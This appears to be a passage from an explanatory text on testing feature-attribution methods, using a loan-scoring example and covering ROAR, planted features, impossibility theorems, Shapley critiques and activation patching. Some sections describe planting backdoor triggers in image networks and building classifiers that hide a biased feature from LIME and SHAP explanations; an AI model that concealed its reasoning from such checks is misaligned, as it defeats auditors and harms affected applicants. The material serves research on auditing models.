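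However, retraining means that the test evaluates a different network from the one someone wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a data set.

Suppose the bank removes transfers by setting them to 1 for every customer. The existing network then gives the applicant 5 − 1 = 4. If the bank also retrains the network, and income and transfers vary equally, the best new rule treats half of any extra inflow as income and gives her 3 + 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 3.5. The conditional version of SHAP used the same output when only her inflow was known, because retraining and conditioning both estimate the missing feature from the remaining one.

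If the bank removes inflow instead, the retrained network has only transfers, which carry no information about income, so it can do no better than give everyone a score of 3. Removing inflow therefore reduces accuracy more than removing transfers does, and a method that ranks inflow first would do better under ROAR. But for the refused applicant, occlusion on the existing network gives transfers the larger score. ROAR comes closer to testing the evidence claim, while the deletion test without retraining comes closer to testing the influence claim.

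The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR have the same feature. Four of the 16 inputs contained the signal, and all 16 contained a shared noise. The other 12 are suppressors, since a linear model can use them to subtract the noise from those four. Hooker and colleagues built a deliberately bad ranking that put these 12 first. Without retraining, removing them quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the inputs with the signal began to disappear. They take this as a success for ROAR. But although the ranking is wrong about which inputs contain the signal, it is not obviously wrong about which inputs the original model uses.

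Retraining also has practical weaknesses. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Zhou and colleagues note that a retrained network may do just as well by switching to a feature the original ignored, so that ROAR rejects a correct explanation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the positions of the missing pixels can also help the new network. For example, if the removed pixels always formed the outline of a bird, the network could recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

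Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR rewards blurry maps. They blurred attribution maps or replaced each score with the highest score nearby, without using the image or the network. Such processing cannot add information about the network. In symbols,

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the map, k is the processing, X is the image, Z stands for the network and the attribution method, and I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the highest nearby score improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems, had the same bias.

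The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left the retrained accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same size reduced it to 28%. Neither choice used any information about a network. A new network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of their large advantage may come from the shape of the areas they remove.

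### Planting a known answer

All these tests would be easier to interpret if we knew which features the network used. Zhou and colleagues made this possible by changing the training data. They collected photographs of eight bird species and, for pairs of species, replaced the true labels with random ones. They then altered every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness, and trained networks to predict the labels. The birds no longer helped to predict the label, so any network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

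They measured what share of the total attribution fell on the set F of pixels that an alteration could affect:

share of F = Σ_{i in F} |φ_i| / Σ_{all i} |φ_i|

For a nearly perfect network, this should be close to 1. For unmarked images, the set includes the place where a watermark would have been, because a network can correctly treat a missing watermark as a sign of the other class.

Of 100 networks, 70 had an accuracy above 95%. The researchers applied five attribution methods to them, including the gradient, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on areas that made up 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that an evenly spread map would have placed there. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead someone about the reasons for a negative decision. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small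 ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

Zhou and colleagues also planted features in beer reviews. They assigned random labels, changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and trained a recurrent network with an attention layer. It classified more than 97% of reviews correctly, which was only possible by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the matching articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the useless ones received 12.6%. This is stronger evidence against reading attention as influence than Jain and Wallace's experiments, because nobody disputes which words the network needed.

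In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used planted triggers instead. They trained image networks to give a specific wrong answer whenever a certain small picture appeared, such as "bullfrog" for any image with a smiley face. The smiley produced that answer 95.8% of the time. They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with triggers and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the trigger's true position.

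Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values did slightly better on average, and many methods did not. The test was easier than searching for an unknown fault because the researchers supplied images that contained the trigger, which someone doing such a search would not have. But a correct map could score lower than an incorrect one. A network might recognise the smiley from its mouth alone, and a map that highlighted only the mouth would then have a lower correlation than one that covered the whole face. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

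Planting a feature shows how well a method works on a network built for the test, but the result may not carry over to a network that relies on something subtler. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar network that must use a known feature, and checking that the method finds it, before explaining the real network. A bank, for example, could randomise its past repayment records, make one column of the credit file match the new labels, train a network on this data, and check whether that column gets nearly all the attribution.

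### Finding bugs that someone introduced on purpose

A developer may only want to know whether something is wrong with a network. In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues introduced four bugs and checked whether attribution methods revealed them.

To test whether attribution maps reveal a network's reliance on a misleading background, the researchers placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present. They then measured how visually similar each method's maps were to a reference map, where 1 means identical. Against a reference that put all the importance on the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best on ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. All methods scored much higher, between 0.78 and 0.98, against a second reference,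 but this was each method's own map of the background, so the test partly compared a method with itself.

Zhou and colleagues dispute the first reference too. They trained a network on the same data and found that it could also recognise the animals without the backgrounds. A map that gave some importance to the dog might therefore have been correct.

The researchers reversed the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so looking at the maps probably wouldn't help someone find the errors.

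The test for lost weights repeats the randomisation test by re-initialising layers of a trained network. Methods such as Guided Backprop again did not reveal damage to the higher layers.

In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing. Its gradient maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing (a visual similarity of 0.7), but the two networks' rankings of which pixels mattered most were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.001).

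The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells networks for classifying dogs. The participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, though some people still recommended the one that relied on backgrounds. Participants firmly rejected networks with wrong labels or lost weights, mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Most people can recognise a wrong dog breed more easily than a bad loan decision, so it is unclear whether the participants would have relied more on the maps in an unfamiliar field. Unlike the participants, the loan applicant sees only one decision and doesn't know what the right one would have been.

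### Hiding a biased feature

The tests so far assume that nobody designed the network to produce misleading explanations. A lender that illegally uses a protected attribute might want a network that hides this. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied on a biased feature when judging real people, while LIME and SHAP explanations attributed the decisions to harmless features. Adebayo and colleagues cite this work among several studies showing that attributions are easy to manipulate.

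LIME and the usual version of SHAP run the network on artificial inputs, so their scores partly describe how it treats made-up customers. Two networks can make the same decision about every real customer and still get different scores, which is a failure of validity.

Randomising the weights would not necessarily expose such a network, because its scores depend on the weights. A deletion test that used similar artificial inputs might not expose it either. A regulator with reason to distrust a lender would do better to examine decisions on real applications, including those from people with similar finances who differ in the protected attribute.

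### Tests for language models

Deleting words from a text also produces unusual inputs, and recent tests for language models try to do it more gently. Two measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, treat each word's attribution score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80% of trials and blanks it out in the rest. Soft-NC does the reverse. Each measure then compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the change:

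Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀  
Soft-NC = Δ / Δ₀

Δ is the size of the change, and Δ₀ is the change when every word is blank. Higher values count as better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports that Soft-NS favours methods that give high scores to many words, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and integrated gradients kept 18, and random scores had the better Soft-NS (0.132 against 0.089).

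Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words, π. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals π. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps half the words on average and the second about a third. For π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second. The square roots of 0.64 and 0.04 are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two methods get the same result after the correction. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the resulting curve.

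Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods with random scores on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five data sets. With the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

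Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because language models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods misorder the top words. Either way, it is a problem for anyone who reads explanations in the usual way, by looking at the few highlighted words. The correction also doesn't solve the validity problem, since text with blanked-out words is still unlike ordinary text. How a test removes words can change its result, as Basu and Chakraborty found for attention weights.

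Madsen and colleagues argue that no test applied afterwards can fully repair this, because ordinary training does not prepare a model to respond sensibly to missing words. They say gradients tend to fail on agreement, since the effect of a tiny change poorly predicts the effect of removing a word, and methods that delete or replace words tend to fail on validity. They therefore trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in words replaced by a blank marker, so that text with blanks is a normal input for it. To score a word, they replace it with the marker and measure how much the output changes.

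ROAR also uses training to make missing features familiar, but it then tests the newly trained network instead of the original. Steerling-8B is trained on blanks before anyone uses it, so people can test the same model that produced the output. This requires developers to plan for explanations from the start. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. A bank that already has a network would have to retrain it, or at least train it further, which might change the network's decisions.

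Valid interventions also don't guarantee that the scores match the network's behavior for every combination of features. Replacing one word at a time is still a form of occlusion. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, the scores can be wrong about the effect of removing both.

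## What attribution scores cannot settle

Even exact attribution scores leave some questions about a network open. Suppose the refused applicant learns that her transfers have a score of −2 and asks whether lowering them a little would help. She can't tell from the score alone, because her transfers can have the same score in two networks that respond to the change in opposite ways.

### Same score, opposite response

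A feature can have the same attribution score in two functions even though increasing it raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Let f₁(x) = x. Let f₂ rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then fall linearly, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both functions output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of +1 in both cases. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f₁ rises to 1.1 and f₂ falls to 0.8.

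Two functions can also behave identically near the input but get different scores. For example, a function that equals x above 0.5 but outputs 3 at x = 0 responds to small changes at x = 1 exactly as f₁ does, but its score is 1 − 3 = −2.

The same thing can happen to the loan applicant. Suppose another bank uses a network with a bend in it:

score = inflow − transfers − 3·ReLU(transfers − 1) + 6·ReLU(transfers − 2)

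With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give +1 to inflow and −2 to transfers, just as they do for the original loan network. This is what happens to her credit score if her inflow stays at 5 and her transfers change:

| Transfers | Original network | Bent network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (her actual value) | 2 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 (the baseline value) | 4 | 4 |

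Lowering the transfers input to 2 would get her approved by the original network and would ruin her score with the bent one.

### The theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that if a network just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties.

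The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the network near the input, for instance that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that this person keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the networks that fit the hypothesis. Then, however the person interprets the scores,

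specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible networks must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and continue in straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

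The proof of the theorem starts with any behaviour g near the input x and any score φ. It constructs a function that follows g near x and then runs in a straight line to the baseline, where its output is g(x) − φ. By completeness, the feature's score is g(x) − (g(x) − φ) = φ. Repeating the construction with a rising g and a falling g gives two networks with the same score. Anyone who sees only φ must respond to both networks in the same way, so being right more often about one means being wrong more often about the other. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features.

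The proof uses completeness only for functions of a single feature, so the theorem may still apply to methods that lack completeness in general. Occlusion gives a score of +1 for both f₁ and f₂, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Bilodeau and colleagues did not prove the result for the conditional version of SHAP, though they expect something similar to hold. The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features, such as whether someone missed a payment, because they have no nearby values.

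The gradient avoids this problem if the question is about a small enough change, since at x = 1 it is 1 for f₁ and −2 for f₂. For larger changes, it can mislead too. On the bent network, the gradient for the applicant's transfers is +2, but lowering them all the way to 1 would raise her score.

Knowing more about the network can also help. If the applicant knows that it is linear, she can recover the weight on transfers by dividing their score by their distance from the baseline, which gives −2/(3 − 1) = −1. A bank could also build a network whose output never rises as transfers increase, but then she would know the direction from the design and wouldn't need the score. The theorem still holds if the only restriction on the network is a limit on how steeply its output can change.

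### Average cases and trained networks

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues examine how often the sign of a score is misleading for simple functions such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time, the score is negative even though raising x would raise the output.

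They also tested trained networks on eight data sets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For each, they trained ten networks and picked 20 inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average above or below the feature's actual value. In a separate task, they asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

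The test of direction was probably too harsh on SHAP and integrated gradients. A high score was treated as meaning that increasing the feature raises the output, which can be wrong even for a linear network if the feature is below its baseline. For example, more inflow always raises the refused applicant's credit score, but her inflow scores −2 when the baseline is the approved applicant, whose inflow is 7. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, perhaps because no feature can be below its minimum. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of reading the scores.

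People do read scores in the simple way used in the experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measure of survival. But a score can be zero where the output is changing steeply. This happens at x = 1 for a function that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1.

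### Asking the network directly

Their advice is to state the question precisely and then run the network on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and we want to know whether it moves by ε or more anywhere within a distance δ above the present value. If it does, it must differ from its present value over a stretch at least ε/L long. A random query falls on that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ), so the probability that n queries all miss it is at most

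(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Eleven queries are enough to detect the change more than 90% of the time when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels. A bank could run that many, but an applicant who has only a list of scores can't run the network.

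### Many equally good models

Even if the bank answers every question about its present network, the answers may change when it retrains. The lender in the earlier example receives identical reports from two credit agencies. Retraining could replace a network that uses only the first report with one that uses only the second. Both networks would make the same decision about every customer, but interventional Shapley values would attribute those decisions entirely to the first report before retraining and entirely to the second afterward.

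Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, base a theorem on such cases. They say that a type of model has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Importance usually means the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over many inputs. They then define three properties that people might want from a ranking of features:

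- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with the scores adding up.

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if the models have the Rashomon property. With two correlated features, j and k, a complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for the model in which k is more important, so it is not faithful to that model.

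Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their project contains 305 checked theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms, and in the process they found two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms. The central theorem depends on none of the 16, only on the assumption that the models have the Rashomon property. A bank can't use Lean to check whether its own data and training method satisfy that assumption.

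Retraining can change which of two highly correlated features ranks as more important when the features are also close to interchangeable. In the loan example, inflow and transfers have a correlation of about 0.7 if income and transfers vary equally, but training always arrives at weights of 1 and −1. Inflow varies more, so it ranks as more important every time. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, even though applicants' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important. But in a breast cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models.

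A survey of 77 public data sets used 20 models for each, all trained with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. In 68% of the data sets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Random sampling in the SHAP calculation explains only a small part of this instability, since repeating the calculation for one fixed network made 11% of pairs unstable.

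In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five features were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top-ranked reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose leaving some pairs of features unranked. Their method, DASH, averages each feature's importance over many retrained models. If two features are interchangeable, their averages move towards the same value, and the bank can report them as tied. To find such pairs, the researchers suggest training five models and dividing the average difference in importance by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. With only five models, though, a real difference could easily go undetected.

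In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the two tumour measurements, the order still differed between averages of 25 models 29.8% of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every average may have used the same ones.

A bank can also refuse to rank features whose scores have overlapping confidence intervals, or delete redundant features, though deleting them changes the model and perhaps its decisions. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help if the correlated features have equal effects on the outcome and similar causal roles.

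Averaging across networks also changes the question, because only one network refused the applicant. If that network reads only the first agency's report, the second report had no influence on her result. A tie between the two reports correctly describes what training tends to produce, but it is wrong about that network. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference between explaining one model and explaining a population of models. If the bank keeps the same network and explains only that one, its ranking can be both faithful and complete.

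### Scores for features that make no difference

Even for a single fixed model, a feature with a large Shapley value may have made no difference to the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a feature's relevance in terms of logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would end that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

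Their example has four yes/no features, which we can imagine as a bank's rule for sending reminders. The bank sends a reminder if a customer is new and exactly one of three documents is missing. (If more are missing, it returns the whole application.) Let x₁ be 0 for a new customer and 1 for an existing one, and let x₂, x₃ and x₄ each be 1 if the corresponding document is missing and 0 otherwise. A new customer who has sent all three documents has the values (0, 0, 0, 0) and gets no reminder. Sending all three documents guarantees this, so it is irrelevant that she is new.

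With all 16 combinations equally likely, the exact Shapley values are:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | No | +0.172 |
| Each of the three documents | Yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest score because Shapley values also include cases where only some features are known. When nothing is known, the probability of a reminder is 3/16, and learning that the customer is new raises it to 3/8. Once all three documents are known to be present, learning that she is new changes nothing, but this is only one of the cases in the average.

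The documents made a reminder less likely and being new made it more likely, so a careful reader who checks the signs of the scores would not conclude that she got no reminder because she was new. But Marques-Silva and Huang argue that being new plays no part in producing this output or in changing it. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 11.65% of them, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one with the same sign.

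If scores are ranked by size, ignoring sign, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and has the largest score in only 0.16%. While 61.7% of the functions have at least one input where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, that figure overstates how common the problem is, because each function has 16 inputs. All these figures treat every possible function as equally likely, including many that no bank would use.

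*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of yes/no features, but doesn't show how often trained networks are affected. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that the counterexamples are too artificial by arguing that their number is enough evidence against the method. It also defends the definition of relevance on the grounds that logicians have used it since the 1990s. But relevance can't replace a score, because it doesn't measure how much a feature matters. For the refused applicant, neither an inflow of 5 nor transfers of 3 guarantees refusal alone, so both features are relevant and relevance can't rank them.

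### Changing what Shapley values divide up

The critics later proposed a repair. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the errors come solely from the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of known features. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes one replacement, in which v is the probability that the model gives the same output it actually gave. In the reminder example, this replacement only reverses the sign of every score, so the irrelevant feature still has the score with the largest magnitude.

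A stricter choice is to set v to 1 if the known features are sufficient for the output and to 0 otherwise. Each document then scores 1/3 and the customer's status scores 0, as the critics would want. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concludes that people can safely use SHAP scores after correcting v.

Whether the stricter v is safe to use still depends on the question. For an applicant with a missed payment and an unpaid tax bill, it gives each problem a score of 1/2 whether either one alone is enough for refusal or both are needed, so, like ordinary Shapley values, it can't distinguish the two policies. Proving that a set of features is sufficient also requires reasoning about every possible value of the other features, which is hard for large networks.

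### When methods agree or disagree

Someone who doubts one score may calculate several to see whether they agree, but often they don't. Krishna and colleagues called this the "disagreement problem" in 2022, according to Caraker and colleagues. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention weights and gradients often ranked the words of a text very differently.

Agreement between methods can also be weak evidence. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so agreement between two such methods is not independent confirmation. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give f₁ and f₂ a score of +1, but their agreement does not help predict which way the output will move.

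Methods can also agree because both flag nearly everything. On the breast cancer data, 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so a large overlap was almost inevitable.

Disagreement between methods can be informative if we know what each one measures. On the bent network, integrated gradients give transfers a score of −2 over a distance of 2, an average slope of −1 between the baseline and the applicant. The gradient at her actual transfers is +2. Both numbers are correct, and their difference shows that the output bends somewhere between those two points, so she should not assume that a small reduction in transfers will have the same effect as a large one.

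### Questions a score can still answer

For both the original and the bent network, occlusion correctly predicts that resetting the applicant's transfers to 1 would raise her score by 2, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. The bank has to run the network to find the effect of any change in between, such as lowering transfers from 3 to 2.

Scores can also help someone decide which changes to test first. SmartCredit has about 100,000 inputs, and Lucie's bank could test the few hundred with the largest gradients by changing each one. But this would miss any input whose effect has levelled off at Lucie's current value, so the bank should also test features that matter to her for other reasons, even if their scores are zero.

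## Intervening on inputs and internal activations

The most direct way to establish an influence claim is to change something in the network and run it again. This requires no weights or attribution scores. What the experiment proves depends on what else changed at the same time. Other changes are easy to control when the bank overwrites one input, but harder to control when a researcher overwrites an activation deep inside a language model.

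### Causes as handles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as handles for moving their effects. A barometer reading is no handle on the weather. It falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to a value, to distinguish this from observing that X has the value. For the loan network, the two give different averages:

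E[score | transfers = 3] = 3  
E[score | do(transfers = 3)] = 4 − 3 = 1

These are the outputs that the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP use when only the applicant's transfers are known.

The philosopher James Woodward, whose theory Grimsley and colleagues applied to attention weights, sets four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone fixes X and overrides its usual causes.
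- It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug breaks this condition if the mere act of treatment makes them feel better.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one.
- Other causes of Y keep their values, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

Overwriting one input on a computer meets all four conditions. Grimsley and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same inside a deep network, because an early variable may affect the output only through later ones, and holding those fixed would block the effect. But the fourth condition has an exception that allows variables on the path from the early variable to the output to change, since they carry the effect.

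The size of one cause's effect can depend on the other causes. If a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or an unpaid tax bill, paying the bill changes the decision only for applicants who have not missed a payment. Anyone reporting an influence therefore has to state which case it concerns and what the intervention held fixed.

### Changing the input and changing the customer

Suppose the bank sets the refused applicant's transfers input to 1 and holds her inflow at 5. Her score rises to 4, which means approval. She hears about this and stops moving money between her accounts.

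| | Inflow | Transfers | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | 5 | 3 | 2 | refused |
| The bank sets the transfers input to 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | approved |
| She stops the transfers | 2 | 0 | 2 | refused |

Her inflow falls to 2, which is her true income, and the bank refuses her again. To see why the two changes have different results, one can write the example as a structural causal model, which Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe as a list of assignments:

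inflow ← s + d  
transfers ← d  
score ← inflow − transfers

The arrows mean that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. The bank's experiment replaces the second line with "transfers ← 1" and keeps the other two. The applicant instead changes d, the money she actually moves. All three lines still hold, so both inputs change.

Causal mediation is the study of the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy by supplying vitamin C. The applicant's transfers affect her score by two routes. When d falls from 3 to 0, the route through inflow lowers the score by 3 and the route through the transfers input raises it by 3, so the total effect is zero. The bank's experiment measured only the second route. Its result correctly describes what would happen if a clerk typed 1 instead of 3, but it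 is useless as advice to her because changing her actual transfers would also change inflow.

Outsiders often can't run the network and have only records of past inputs and outputs. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input like a drug in a medical study and estimate its effect from such records, adjusting for the other inputs. In the loan data, transfers alone show no relation to the score, but among customers with the same inflow, the score is 1 lower for each extra thousand in transfers, so the adjustment recovers the weight. This requires customers with the same inflow but different transfers. It also requires a record of every input that could distort the comparison, which is easier to get for a network than for a patient because only the listed inputs can affect the network's output. The estimate still describes the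 effect of the input, not of the customer's behaviour.

### Patching an activation

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal parts of a network carry an effect. In outline, following *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it works like this:

1. Run the network on an input that produces the behaviour of interest, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a second input that lacks the behaviour but differs as little as possible otherwise.
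3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the first.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward that of the first run.

If the behaviour returns, the activation is causally relevant to it, at least for inputs like the ones tested.

Suppose another bank's network computes the same scores as the loan network through two hidden units:

a₁ = inflow + transfers  
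a₂ = 2 × transfers  
score = a₁ − a₂

The average applicant has activations a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 2, which give a score of 5 − 2 = 3. The refused applicant has a₁ = 8 and a₂ = 6, which give a score of 8 − 6 = 2. Copying a₁ from the average applicant's run into the refused applicant's changes the score to 5 − 6 = −1. Copying a₂ instead changes it to 8 − 2 = 6. Both units influence the score, but neither patch produces the average applicant's 3, because the network represents income as the difference between the two activations.

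### Matching a network to a program

Besides showing that a unit matters, a researcher often wants to show what steps the network follows, for example that it first works out a customer's income and then compares it with 2.5. A causal abstraction is a simple program meant to describe these steps. This one predicts that the bank would approve the refused applicant if she had the average applicant's income and everything else about her case stayed the same. The researcher tests this with an interchange intervention, replacing the activations in the part of the network that supposedly holds income with those from the average applicant's case.

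Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain a method called distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for variables spread over several units. It translates the activations h into new coordinates Wh, swaps the coordinates that stand for the variable, and translates back:

ĥ = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h_target + D W h_source ]

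D selects the coordinates to swap, and I − D keeps the rest. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts W so that the outputs after swapping match the program's predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new cases in which they match.

For the two-unit network, suitable coordinates are a₁ − a₂ and a₂. The refused applicant's values are 2 and 6. Replacing the 2 with the average applicant's 3 and converting back gives a₁ = 9 and a₂ = 6. The score is then 3, and the bank approves her, as the program predicts. The swap works for every pair of customers, so the accuracy is 100%.

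### Internal features and attribution graphs

A language model has far too many units to examine this way, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers break the model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that turns a list of activations into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then approximately rebuilds the original from it. One number in the long list might be nonzero only for text about Texas. Researchers call these numbers features, a word they also use for inputs, so "internal feature" is clearer when discussing both. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts the autoencoder with a transcoder, which uses the same kind of sparse list to approximate what a layer does to its input.

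In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for two models at Anthropic, replacing the units in the layers between the attention layers with internal features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. The models with transcoders only approximated the originals. For an 18-layer research model, the version with the transcoder chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

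To study one prompt, they therefore added the transcoder's errors back in as constants and froze the attention weights at the values the original model had computed. The outputs then match exactly, but only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. In an attribution graph, the active internal features are points, and an arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

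A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

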